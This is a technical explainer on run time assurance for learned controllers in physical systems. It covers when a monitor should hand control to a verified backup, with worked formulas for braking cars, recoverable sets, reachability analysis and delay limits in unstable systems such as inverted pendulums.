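# When to override a learned controller: intervention timing and correction margins in safety-critical systems

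## Background: a learned controller, a monitor and a backup

Run time assurance is the practice of supervising a controller while it operates and overriding it when safety requires. The controller may be a pilot or ordinary software, but much of the current interest concerns learned controllers, which are programs, usually neural networks, that learn their behaviour from data or by trial and error and that nobody has proved safe. In such a system, a monitor watches for danger and determines when to hand control to a simpler, trusted backup controller. The override must come early enough to leave the backup the time, distance and control force it needs to correct the situation, but overriding too early loses performance that the learned controller could have delivered safely.

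### The control loop

A controller is one part of a loop. Sensors measure the system, and a computer combines the measurements into an estimate of its state, the quantities needed to predict what the system will do next under given commands. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state is its distance from the wall and its speed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses eight numbers for two aircraft flying in formation at one altitude: two position coordinates and two velocity components for each aircraft. The controller uses the estimated state to compute a command, such as a braking force or a rudder angle. An actuator, such as the brake or the motor that turns the rudder, carries out the command, and the sensors measure the system again.

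The loop repeats many times a minute or many times a second, depending on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues use ten decisions a second in their simulation of a vehicle approaching an obstacle and one a second for a slowly drifting spacecraft. A machine that falls over quickly needs far more. Between decisions, the command typically stays constant while the machine keeps moving. Actuators also have limits, so no controller can make a vehicle slow down faster than its brakes allow.

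### Why testing and proof fall short

Safety-critical industries require strong evidence before a controller goes into service. In commercial aviation, designers must show that safety constraints hold for every failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing rarely reaches such figures. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that an autonomous fleet of road vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles to give 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below the human rate of about one death per 100 million miles. The paper adds that any change to the code invalidates the evidence from those miles. This is a serious problem for learned systems, because retraining a network is such a change and developers retrain often.

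The alternative is mathematical proof, which takes a lot of work even for conventional code. The developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, wrote some 200,000 lines of proof over 25 to 30 person-years. For neural networks, Jackson and colleagues identify a more basic obstacle, the lack of an exact specification. Engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write a short, exact description of which camera images contain a pedestrian, and without one there is nothing to prove the network correct against. Tools for verifying networks have improved since 2021, but the survey *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists the size of the networks and the narrow range of properties that one can express as open problems.

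*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways trained networks can fail in operation. They may receive inputs unlike their training data. An attacker can cause a confident wrong output by adding to the input a disturbance too small for a person to notice. Timing is also erratic, because the software and graphics processors that run neural networks are designed for good average speed and do not guarantee a maximum response time. Even a correct braking command may be useless if it arrives half a second late.

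### Supervision from outside

If engineers cannot establish that the learned controller is safe, they can try to make the system safe whatever the controller does. The monitor needs the state, the proposed command and a model of how the machine moves, but not the network's weights or the reasons for its output. Engineers must then verify the monitor and the backup instead, and these can be small. Jackson and colleagues give the existing example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex, highly optimised controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. The general pattern of a fast unverified controller, a trusted one and a switch between them is called the Simplex architecture.

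The backup does not have to do the learned controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference between the two as fundamental to the design. A backup that can only stop a car in its lane cannot take a passenger to their destination, but it may be simple enough to verify.

With this design, developers could also retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this holds in a draft paper, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. One obvious condition is that the controller can reach the actuators only through the monitor. Nesti and colleagues built a system along these lines. The network runs on Linux in one virtual machine, while sensing, monitoring, backup and actuation run in a second, isolated virtual machine on the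 same chip. If the network fails, stalls or is taken over by an attacker, the backup can still control the motors.

The other condition is that the monitor must guarantee, with a stated error probability, that the entire set of commands it would accept contains no unsafe one. This matters because many learned planners keep submitting new commands when the monitor rejects them. Suppose that every command is unsafe and that the monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one, with independent errors. The chance that it accepts at least one is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty, even if the controller is not malicious. Given the guarantee, Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of a violation during a run is at most the sum of the monitor's error probabilities at each step plus the residual risk in the design-time safety argument. This bound is the same for any controller.

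### One cycle

In the simplest version, the learned controller reads the state and proposes a command on each pass through the loop. The monitor predicts the state that command would produce one step later and checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe from there. If so, the actuators receive the proposed command unchanged; if not, they receive the backup's command. In some designs, the filter can instead alter the proposed command as little as possible while keeping the system safe.

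*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives a concrete instance. The monitor there tracks a safety-critical quantity q, in effect a tilt angle. With τ for the time until the next decision, v for the current rate of change of q, and a for the acceleration that a simplified model predicts under the proposed command, the forecast is

q + τv + ½τ²a.

If the size of this forecast exceeds a threshold, the monitor discards the learned command. The backup then applies a correction proportional to the deviation from the target state, and the loop switches to its shortest interval between decisions. The correction grows with the tilt until the actuator reaches its limit. With a hypothetical correction of 50 newtons per radian and a limit of 10 newtons, that happens at 0.2 radians. The designers set the threshold below this angle so that the backup takes over while the actuator can still supply the full correction.

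Once the danger has passed, the monitor can return control to the learned controller, and the ordinary cycle resumes.

### The car and the wall

If a learned controller is driving a car towards a wall and the backup can only brake as hard as the tyres allow, the monitor must step in before the car is too close to stop. Hobbs and colleagues observe that a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed, but no brake can stop it from doing so. The faster the car is going, the further from the wall it must start braking.

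A common policy is to forecast where the learned controller is heading and intervene when the forecast contains a crash. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that, because of inertia and delay, the backup can then take over too late to prevent the crash. Suppose a car is two seconds from a wall and needs three seconds to stop. A one-second forecast finds no collision, even though the car can no longer stop in time. A longer forecast would catch this case but fail for a faster car. The monitor has to check whether the backup could still stop the car in time if it began braking after the next command had taken effect. The recoverable set consists of the states in which it could.

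A designer could also make the backup brake much earlier. The car would then stop comfortably even on a wet road, with a slow brake and a poor distance sensor. But earlier braking leaves the learned controller less room to drive. The car would also stop in front of every wall that the learned controller was about to steer around, and with a large enough margin it would never move.

### Measures of freedom and margin

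The time available is how long the backup can wait to start and still succeed. It is zero at the last moment when starting the backup would work, and negative after that. The correction margin is the time available when the backup takes effect, which is later than when the monitor triggers it. For example, if the monitor triggers the brakes with 2 seconds available and they need half a second to take effect, the correction margin is 1.5 seconds, provided the car doesn't change course or speed in between.

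Utilization measures the learned controller's freedom as the share of operating time during which it is in control. Miller and colleagues report it next to the minimum time to collision over the whole run, which turns negative when a violation occurs. This is sensible because a monitor that never intervenes gives a utilization of 100%, even if the system is unsafe. The number of activations counts how often the backup takes over. Hobbs and colleagues use a similar name for the seconds or time steps that the recovery manoeuvre is in control, which is closer to the reverse of utilization. Ten one-second interventions in an hour give the same utilization as a single ten-second one, 99.7%, but passengers would notice the difference. It also matters how far each intervention moves the command from what the learned controller proposed.

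The size of the safe operating region is the volume of the set of states in which the supervised system can move. A larger region gives the learned controller more freedom to act. Two monitors for the same hazard can have regions of very different sizes, because methods for computing these regions often exclude safe states.

A monitor can fail to respond to an imminent violation, which is a missed detection, or intervene when no violation is imminent, which is a false alarm. If the null hypothesis is "no danger", a false alarm is a Type I error and a missed detection is a Type II error. The acceptable rate of each depends on the harm it does. In a lift, doors that close on a person are intolerable, while an unnecessary stop means that someone has to take the stairs. On a motorway, braking hard for an obstacle that does not exist is itself a hazard. The term "nuisance intervention" covers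 false alarms and also interventions that were justified in the end but came before a competent operator would have acted.

Better thresholds cannot eliminate both needless and missed interventions if the sensors are poor. Jackson and colleagues give the example of using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, in snow. A monitor that treats every nearby reflection as an obstacle brakes for snowflakes. A crude filter that discards the snowflakes may also discard real obstacles, and a filter that can tell them apart may be too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues propose that the main controller select the sensor readings that show a clear path, leaving the monitor the easier task of checking them. The sensor signs each reading so that the controller cannot forge it.

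Wan and colleagues quantify the underlying limit for two states that require different decisions. They show that the monitor's usefulness, roughly the chance that it lets through a command that the true state permits, is at most α + δ. Here α is the allowed risk that the monitor accepts something unsafe, and δ measures how well its observations distinguish the two states, from 0 (identical) to 1 (fully distinct). If the two states look identical and the allowed risk is 1%, the guaranteed chance of letting through a permitted command is at most 1%. This limit applies to any decision rule that uses the same observations, but a better sensor can raise it.

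### When supervision does not fit

Run time assurance adds cost, complexity, components that can fail and openings for cyber-attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. They also say it may be an unnecessary complication where nothing safety-critical or mission-critical is at stake.

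Run time assurance also requires a safe state that the system can reach. A ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it at a safe distance. If designers can't identify such a state, or a backup that reliably reaches it in time, the monitor has no safe alternative to switch to. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) defines run time assurance as requiring both a backup and a switching condition, so an alarm alone does not qualify. The survey also warns that frequent unnecessary stops leave the conflict between safety and usefulness unresolved, which makes a backup that stops the system whenever there is doubt a weak solution.

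Even when the backup is good, Hobbs and colleagues intend the monitor and backup to add to confidence in the main controller, not to make that confidence unnecessary. This is in slight tension with the bound that Wan and colleagues prove, which does not depend on the controller's quality. But the bound assumes that the monitor's error probabilities hold in every situation the controller can bring about. In practice, engineers estimate those probabilities from models and tests, and a bad controller will spend more time in situations the tests never covered.

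## The last moment at which correction still works

An override comes in time only if it happens before the system crosses a boundary in its state space beyond which the backup can no longer prevent harm. For a few simple systems, a formula gives this boundary and also how much is lost by acting too late or too early. For most real systems, engineers have to compute the boundary, either before the system runs or while it is running.

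### Unharmed and already lost

A designer first writes each safety requirement as a function of the system's state that is negative when the system violates the requirement. The constraint set contains the states where none of these functions is negative. In the formation-flying example of Hobbs and colleagues, the two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, so the function is their separation in metres minus 30.

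The constraint set describes only the present, so it includes states from which no control action can prevent a violation, such as that of the car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour. A wingman 31 metres from the leader and closing fast may also be in such a state if it cannot turn, climb or descend quickly enough.

The recoverable set excludes such states. It contains the states from which a given backup controller can keep the system in the constraint set forever. A system that starts in the recoverable set and follows the backup never leaves it, because the backup can still keep the system in the constraint set from every state along the way. Control engineers call a set with this property forward invariant.

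Different backup controllers have different recoverable sets, so whether a state is safe depends on the backup. The viability kernel does not depend on this choice. It is the largest set of states from which some permitted control can keep the system safe forever. Every recoverable set lies inside the kernel, and the kernel lies inside the constraint set. Outside the kernel, no controller can keep the system safe. If a state is inside the kernel but outside the recoverable set, the backup that the designers chose cannot keep the system safe, but some other permitted control could.

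### A mass with limited braking

Hobbs and colleagues work out the boundary for a mass that moves along a line towards an obstacle at position zero. The position x₁ is negative before the obstacle, and the velocity x₂ is positive when the mass is approaching. The command u is the acceleration, which must lie between −1 and 1. Engineers call this system the double integrator, because integrating the command twice gives the position. The constraint set is x₁ ≤ 0.

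The backup applies full braking, u = −1. The velocity then falls by one unit per unit of time, so the mass stops after x₂ units of time. Its average speed on the way is x₂/2, and it covers a distance of x₂²/2. It stops short of the obstacle if this distance is no greater than −x₁, which gives the condition

h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0.

If the mass is at rest or moving away from the obstacle, only its position matters. If it is moving toward the obstacle, the highest safe speed at position x₁ is √(−2x₁), which is 2 at two units from the obstacle and 1 at half a unit. No permitted command brakes harder than u = −1, so the recoverable set of this backup is also the viability kernel.

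The rate of change of h is −2x₂(1 + u). On the boundary, full braking keeps h at zero, and the mass slides along the boundary until it comes to rest exactly at the obstacle. Any other command makes h negative, and a collision is then certain. Strictly inside the kernel, every permitted command is harmless if it lasts a short enough time. A monitor with perfect information could therefore leave the learned controller free until the state reaches the boundary, and then apply full braking.

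### The time available to a car

For a car at speed v whose brakes can slow it at a rate b, the stopping distance is v²/(2b). If the wall is d metres away and the car holds its speed until the brakes act, the time available is the spare distance divided by the speed:

time available = d/v − v/(2b).

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 60 metres from a wall, it has 35 metres to spare, so braking must begin within 1.75 seconds to avoid a collision.

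The first term in the formula is the time to collision, which is 3 seconds here. A monitor that used only this term would treat a car travelling at 40 m/s, 120 metres from the wall, the same way, because it is also 3 seconds from collision. But the faster car needs 100 metres to stop, so its time available is only half a second.

### The price of acting late

Suppose the brakes start δ seconds after the last workable moment. The car has travelled an extra vδ metres at full speed, so the wall now stands vδ metres short of the point where the car would have stopped. Each metre of braking takes 2b off the square of the speed. The missing metres therefore leave a squared speed of 2bvδ at the wall:

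impact speed = √(2bvδ).

If the car travelling at 20 m/s brakes 0.1 seconds too late, it is 2 metres short of the distance it needs to stop and hits the wall at 5.7 m/s, about 20 km/h. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, it hits at 11.3 m/s. With a delay of 1.25 seconds, it reaches the wall before the brakes act and hits at the full 20 m/s.

The first moments of delay add the most to the impact speed. The first tenth of a second adds 5.7 m/s, while the tenth from 1.15 to 1.25 seconds adds only 0.8 m/s. This is because braking late removes the final metres of the stop, where the car is moving slowly and the brakes take off the most speed per metre.

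The energy of the impact depends on the square of the speed, so unlike the speed, it grows in proportion to the delay. Each tenth of a second adds 8% of the car's original energy. The first tenth therefore does the most damage only if harm is proportional to speed rather than energy. A backup should still brake after the boundary has passed, since braking a tenth of a second late removes 92% of the energy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the best response to an inevitable collision may be to minimise the damage rather than to drive the state back towards the safe set.

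### The price of acting early

A monitor can avoid lateness by insisting on a margin. If it requires at least m seconds of time available, the car's speed has to satisfy d/v − v/(2b) ≥ m. Multiplying by 2bv turns this into v² + 2bmv − 2bd ≤ 0, and the highest speed that satisfies it is

v = −bm + √(b²m² + 2bd).

With braking of 8 m/s², the formula gives these speed limits:

| Distance to the wall | No margin | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s |
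|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 8.9 m/s | 5.8 m/s | 4.0 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| 25 m | 20.0 m/s | 16.4 m/s | 13.5 m/s | 11.3 m/s |
| 100 m | 40.0 m/s | 36.2 m/s | 32.8 m/s | 29.8 m/s |

A margin of 1.5 seconds lowers the learned controller's top speed by 26% at 100 metres from the wall, 43% at 25 metres and two thirds at 5 metres. Far from the wall, the loss approaches bm, or 12 m/s, which is small compared with the speeds possible there. Close to the wall, the top speed approaches d/m, and the strength of the brakes hardly matters. A fixed margin in seconds therefore causes the largest proportional loss of speed in slow work at close quarters, such as parking.

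Intervening slightly late does much more harm than intervening slightly early. At 25 metres, a margin of a tenth of a second lowers the speed limit by 0.8 m/s, while a tenth of a second of lateness at 20 m/s ends in a 5.7 m/s impact. This is a strong argument for having some margin, because delay or weak brakes will use up part of it. It doesn't determine how large the margin should be, because the margin lowers the speed limit on every approach to a wall, while lateness matters only on the approaches where the monitor has to act and acts too late.

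### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The formula for the car is simple because only one backup makes sense and only two numbers describe the state. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the general method for finding the boundary. It starts from the failure set, the states in which harm has occurred, and works backwards to find every state that leads there no matter what the controller does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) is a tutorial on the method.

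The method treats the problem as a game between the controller, which acts to keep the system out of the failure set, and a disturbance, such as wind, which pushes the system into it. For two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, the second aircraft can be the disturbance. The method lets the disturbance depend on the controller's choice at each instant. Wind doesn't react to the controls, but this assumption covers the worst case, because the wind could happen to be the worst one for whatever the controller does.

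Engineers call the resulting region the backward reachable tube. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines it as the states from which the system will enter the failure set within a chosen time under some worst-case disturbance, no matter what control is applied. The backward reachable set, by contrast, contains only the states that lead to failure at exactly the end of that time. Safety analysis needs the tube because a system can enter the failure set and leave it before the time ends. For example, a simulated car that drives through a wall has crashed even if it ends up on the other side.

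To compute the tube, let l(x) be the distance from state x to the failure set, counted as negative inside it. Let V(x, t) be the smallest value that l will take between time t and the end of the horizon if both players do their best. At the end of the horizon V equals l. Before that, the smallest value is either the present one or the one still to come, so

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state, t + Δt) },

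where u is the command and w the disturbance. The computer begins at the end of the horizon and applies this rule step by step back to the present. As the time step shrinks, the rule becomes a partial differential equation, from which the method takes its name. The tube consists of the states where V is zero or negative. If the horizon is long enough, the states left over are the viability kernel, allowing for disturbance. The calculation also produces a backup, since the command that achieves the maximum at each state is the best one available there.

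For the car, V is the distance left when it has stopped, d − v²/(2b), and setting this to zero gives the same 25 metres as before. If the disturbance can reduce braking by up to 2 m/s², the required distance rises to 33 metres.

The standard method is difficult to scale because it stores V on a grid covering all the states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points along each axis, two variables need 10,000 points and four need 100 million. The eight variables of the formation-flying example need 10¹⁶ points, which would take 40 million gigabytes to store at four bytes each. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still gives this growth as the reason the classical method is limited to systems with few dimensions.

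Bansal and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the computation. An engineer can split some systems into subsystems, solve each one separately, and combine the results. Researchers have used this to compute sets for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables. If the subsystems affect each other too strongly, the engineer can treat some variables as disturbances. This makes the boundary conservative, because the method assumes worst-case values for variables that the controller could partly predict. Neural networks can also approximate V without a grid. When the tutorial appeared, researchers had tried this on systems with two and three variables, and they did not yet know how far the safety guarantee would still hold. Errors in V matter most where V is near zero, because they can put a state from which correction no longer works on the safe side of the boundary.

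### Smaller sets computed in advance

Computing the exact kernel takes so much computing power that engineers often settle for a smaller safe set that they can describe with a formula. They do the difficult computation offline, so in operation the monitor only has to evaluate a function h of the state and check that it isn't negative. This check takes very little computing power and finishes in a predictable time.

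Actuator limits make sets of recoverable states hard to find. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which applies safety filters to the VISTA F-16 jet, notes that systematic constructions exist when the control input is unbounded, but that construction becomes quite difficult when it is bounded. If a car heading toward a wall had unlimited braking, for example, it could stop anywhere, so every state short of the wall would be recoverable.

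A common approach is to find a function of the state that always falls while the backup is running, much as the energy of a damped pendulum falls. This is called a Lyapunov function. The system can never climb from a low value to a higher one, so any region of the form "V is at most 1" is forward invariant. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a mass whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. The constraint set is a square, and their function

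V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

gives an ellipse inside it. The ellipse covers about 69% of the square. With acceleration limited to between −1 and 1, the viability kernel covers about 92%. A monitor that used the ellipse would therefore override the learned controller in many states from which full braking could still have saved the system.

A second drawback of offline sets is that each is computed for a specific system model and specific constraints. If an obstacle moves or the vehicle takes on a heavy load, the engineers may have to recompute the set.

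### Simulating the backup during operation

Alternatively, the monitor can test each state as it comes up, by simulating the backup from the state that the proposed command would produce. It only has to check the states that the system reaches, so it doesn't need a map of the whole boundary.

A simulation covers only a finite time, so it can't show by itself that a system will stay safe indefinitely. The solution is to require that the simulated run end in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as those in which a car is at rest. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the recoverable set as the states from which the backup controller keeps the system in the constraint set throughout a horizon T and brings it into the known safe set by the end. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) proves that, for any horizon, the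 states that pass this test form a set that contains the known safe set and in which control can keep the system indefinitely.

A longer simulation horizon lets the monitor approve more states, up to the limit of what the backup controller can do. If the monitor simulates one second and requires the car to end at rest, it can only approve speeds up to 8 m/s, because the brakes can't remove more speed than that in a second. It would reject anything faster even with the wall a kilometre away. To approve 20 m/s, it has to simulate at least 2.5 seconds.

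Longer simulations take more computing time and are less accurate, because model errors build up along the predicted path. The simulation also checks the path only at separate instants. *SafeSpace* (2026) points out that the set obtained from these samples is a relaxed version of the true one, so it can include states that the true set excludes. If the monitor checks a car's path every tenth of a second, a car at 20 m/s moves 2 metres between checks, enough to pass through a thin barrier undetected. Hobbs and colleagues suggest using smaller time steps or shrinking the constraint set slightly to allow for movement between checks.

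On simple systems, simulating online and using a set computed offline give nearly the same result. Hobbs and colleagues tested a switching monitor of each kind on the double integrator, with a primary controller that always accelerated towards the obstacle. The two monitors behaved almost identically, although the online one had no formula for the set's boundary.

For larger systems, the best designs combine the two. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) built a monitor for a spacecraft that must keep one axis within a fixed angle of a target direction. Five numbers describe the state. The team computed a small safe end set offline. In operation, the monitor computes a box containing every state the proposed command could lead to, allowing for disturbance. From this box it computes further boxes for the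 backup manoeuvre. If they all respect the pointing limit and the last one lies entirely inside the end set, the monitor passes the command. Otherwise the backup takes over. The team tested this on a laboratory platform with a person giving unsafe commands by joystick. Each check took about 1 millisecond, and the platform updated its commands about every 100 milliseconds.

Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, used the same kind of box for two quadrotors on a collision course. The pair has eight state variables, as many as the formation-flying example and too many for a full grid. Their onboard computer found the reachable set in under 5 milliseconds and computed a corrected command in under 1 millisecond more, which allowed 100 updates a second. The method is fast because a mathematical property of these systems lets one simulation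 track two opposite corners of the box at once. However, a box is a crude shape that usually contains states the system could never reach, and if one of these is unsafe, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily.

In this design, the backup serves as proof that a way out still exists, and it may never have to fly the vehicle. The filter adjusts the learned controller's commands to keep a way out available.

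### Why a better backup gives more freedom and more margin

Improving the backup moves the last moment later, because the recoverable set depends on the backup. If the car in the earlier example is again travelling at 20 m/s but its backup brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the wall, that leaves half a second to intervene. Braking at 8 m/s² would leave 1.75 seconds.

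The designer can divide this gain between a larger margin and more freedom for the learned controller. If the monitor still triggers at 60 metres, the margin grows from 0.5 to 1.75 seconds. If it triggers at 35 metres, the margin stays at 0.5 seconds. Triggering at 45 metres gives the learned controller 15 more metres and doubles the margin to one second. With a fixed backup, giving the learned controller more freedom shrinks the margin, but a better backup can increase both.

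A backup doesn't have to be weak to be poor. Hobbs and colleagues analyse a vehicle that moves at constant speed near a wall and can only steer. Its backup is to turn left as sharply as possible and keep circling. If the tightest turning circle has a radius of 1, x₁ is the distance to the wall, and x₂ is the angle between the vehicle's heading and the direction straight away from the wall, the backup works when

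x₁ ≥ 1 + sin x₂.

If the backup controller circles left at the vehicle's minimum turning radius, a vehicle heading straight at the wall needs one radius of clearance. A vehicle driving parallel to the wall, with the wall on its left, needs two because the turn takes it towards the wall. A vehicle driving directly away still needs one because the circle brings it back. Adding a right-hand circle as a second backup removes the need for clearance in the parallel case, and letting the vehicle drive straight removes it when the vehicle is already heading away. No backup can reduce the one radius needed head-on, because the vehicle cannot turn more tightly. That part of the boundary is set by the viability kernel, and only a more agile vehicle could move it.

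Poor backups therefore restrict learned controllers that would have stayed safe without intervention. Kim and colleagues identify this as a general source of excessive caution in these filters, which often judge a state by whether the backup could recover from it.

Engineers can also compute a better backup. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, start with a small safe set and a simple controller that keeps the system inside it. Their program then searches for a larger set around it and a second controller that brings the system from anywhere in the larger set into the small one, without exceeding the actuator limits or leaving the constraint set. The new backup uses the second controller until the system reaches the small set, then switches to the original one.

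The program avoids a grid by working with polynomials. A polynomial that is a sum of squares is never negative, so writing an expression in this form proves an inequality over a whole region at once. The equations of motion must be polynomials or have good polynomial approximations. The program also improves the set and the controller in alternating steps, so it may stop at a pair that is better than similar pairs but not the best overall.

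A more capable backup is usually harder to verify. Hobbs and colleagues describe a way round this for monitors that simulate online. The backup, which can be a neural network, proposes a recovery path, and the monitor checks that the path is feasible and safe before relying on it. If the backup later fails to find a new path, the system follows the last one that passed the check until it reaches the safe end set.

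## How the system's dynamics set the time available

An override takes effect only after a reaction delay τ, which runs from the moment the state crosses the monitor's threshold to the moment the backup's command acts on the machine. How much a given delay matters depends on how the machine moves in the meantime. A car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres during a half-second delay, and a monitor can compensate by triggering 10 metres earlier. With the same delay, a simple feedback controller cannot balance a 30-centimetre ruler on end, however early it starts.

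### Inertia

A body moving at speed v travels a distance vτ during a delay τ, and then its braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. For a car that brakes at b = 8 m/s² after a delay of half a second, the delay accounts for 2.5 of the 4.1 metres it needs to stop from 5 m/s, but only 20 of the 120 metres it needs from 40 m/s. The two distances are equal at v = 2bτ, which is 8 m/s here. Halving the delay shortens the total distance more than doubling the braking force does below that speed, and less above it.

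This assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If the learned controller is instead accelerating towards the wall at 3 m/s² when the monitor triggers at 20 m/s, the car covers 10.4 metres in the half second instead of 10. It is then travelling at 21.5 m/s and needs 28.9 metres to stop instead of 25. The total rises from 35 to 39.3 metres, and nearly all of the increase comes from the higher speed at which braking starts.

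*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for the state's movement during a time step. The designer shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the step lasts, and the monitor switches to the backup controller when the state leaves the smaller set.

For a system with inertia, this margin is finite however long the delay. A car at a steady 20 m/s travels only 40 metres during a two-second delay. If the sensors have enough range and the road is clear for long enough, some threshold is always early enough.

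### Instability

An unstable system moves away from its target by itself, and it moves faster the further away it is. The simplest model is

ẋ = λx + u, with |u| ≤ U.

Here x is the deviation from the target, ẋ is its rate of change, u is the control force in suitable units, and λ is the growth rate. Without control, the deviation grows by a factor of e^(λt) in time t, so it doubles every ln 2/λ seconds.

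Suppose x is positive. The strongest correction is u = −U, which gives ẋ = λx − U. The deviation shrinks only if ẋ is negative, so x must be below U/λ. The same argument holds for negative x, so the recoverable set is |x| < U/λ. Beyond it, the deviation grows even when the backup applies its full correction.

*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), based on a 1989 lecture, extends this argument to any linear system with an unstable direction of motion. If the control force is limited, such a system always has states from which it diverges whatever the controller does. Stein adds that a limit on the actuator's speed has the same effect.

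Now suppose that the monitor triggers at a positive deviation x₀ and the backup takes effect τ seconds later. If the learned controller applies no force in the meantime, the deviation grows to x₀e^(λτ). This must still be below U/λ, so the threshold must satisfy

x₀ < (U/λ)e^(−λτ).

The learned controller might instead push the wrong way with full force, u = +U. Solving the equation then gives

x(τ) = (x₀ + U/λ)e^(λτ) − U/λ,

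and requiring this to be below U/λ gives

x₀ < (U/λ)(2e^(−λτ) − 1).

The right-hand side falls to zero when τ = ln 2/λ, which is also the time in which an uncorrected deviation doubles. For a growth rate of 6 per second, the highest workable thresholds, as a share of U/λ, are:

| Reaction delay | Learned controller applies no force | Learned controller pushes the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100% | 100% |
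| 0.02 s | 89% | 77% |
| 0.05 s | 74% | 48% |
| 0.1 s | 55% | 10% |
| 0.116 s | 50% | 0% |

If the delay is longer than 0.116 seconds, no threshold can trigger the backup early enough. Even if the system is exactly on target when the learned controller starts to push it away, it will leave the recoverable set before the backup acts.

Even in the milder case, each halving of the threshold adds only 0.116 seconds to the allowable delay, so a threshold of one hundredth of U/λ allows a delay of only 0.77 seconds. Sensor noise may well hide deviations as small as that threshold.

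Limiting the learned controller's force helps more. If it can use only half of the force available to the backup, the critical delay rises from ln 2/λ to ln 3/λ, or 0.183 seconds. With a quarter of the force, the delay is ln 5/λ, or 0.268 seconds. However, the learned controller can then recover only from smaller deviations on its own, so the monitor may have to intervene more often after a gust or a bump.

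Harm may also begin at a deviation c from the target that is smaller than U/λ. The critical delay is then ln(1 + λc/U)/λ. If c is half of U/λ, the delay is 0.068 seconds instead of 0.116.

A safety filter that ignores the actuator's force limit can fail on such a system even without delay. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) tests this on a simulated inverted pendulum, a stick that balances above its pivot, whose main controller lets it fall. The filter that ignores the limit restricts how fast the pendulum may approach the edge of the constraint set. It commands more force than the actuator can deliver, and the pendulum leaves the set. A second filter, which checks whether a backup controller with limited force could still recover, keeps the pendulum inside.

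In *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits* (2018), the main controller steers a 1.2-metre pendulum toward a target just beyond the point of no return. The safety controller applies its full decelerating force before the pendulum reaches the edge of the safe region, and the pendulum stops inside it. In another study, Nesti and colleagues ran their neural network, monitor and backup on a Furuta pendulum, a stick hinged to the end of a rotating arm.

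### How long a delay a balancing controller can tolerate

The limit of ln 2/λ applies to the handover. It assumes that the backup works without delay once it has taken over, but in practice each of its corrections also relies on old measurements. That delay sets a second limit, which engineers have studied mostly on the inverted pendulum.

A pendulum has two state variables, its angle θ and rate of rotation θ̇. The combination θ + θ̇/λ follows the same equation as x above, with a rescaled force, so the same limit on the handover applies. If all the mass is at the tip, Stein gives the growth rate as √(g/l), where l is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A shorter pendulum therefore falls away from upright faster.

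The standard balancing controller applies a force that depends on the angle and the rate of rotation, both measured τ seconds ago. According to *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021), it can keep the pendulum upright only if the delay is less than √(2l/g), or √2/λ in terms of the growth rate. This is about twice the limit for the handover. At a growth rate of 6 per second, the limit is 0.236 seconds for balancing and 0.116 seconds for the handover. A backup with a delay of 0.2 seconds could therefore narrowly balance the pendulum by itself, but be unable to recover it after taking over from a learned controller that pushes the wrong way.

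*Bifurcation Analysis of Systems with Delays* (2020) measures time in units of the pendulum's time scale, so shortening the pendulum is equivalent to lengthening the delay. A delay that is small in these units does little harm. *To react or not to react?* (2014) models a person balancing a heavily damped stick on a screen and finds that a short delay only makes the swings larger.

In *Virtual stick balancing*, Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019) tested the limit on 27 people. For a uniform stick, the theory gives ¾gτ² as the shortest length a person can balance, so doubling the delay τ makes the shortest stick four times as long. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* gives estimates of 0.08 to 0.22 seconds for the human delay in balancing a stick on a fingertip, which would put the shortest stick between 5 and 36 centimetres.

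The participants balanced a simulated stick by moving a computer mouse. Their reactions took 0.27 seconds on average, the equipment added 0.12 seconds, and the team added up to 0.3 seconds more in steps of 0.05. At each delay, the team looked for the shortest stick that each participant could keep within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. For 21 of the 27 people, this length closely followed the square of the delay.

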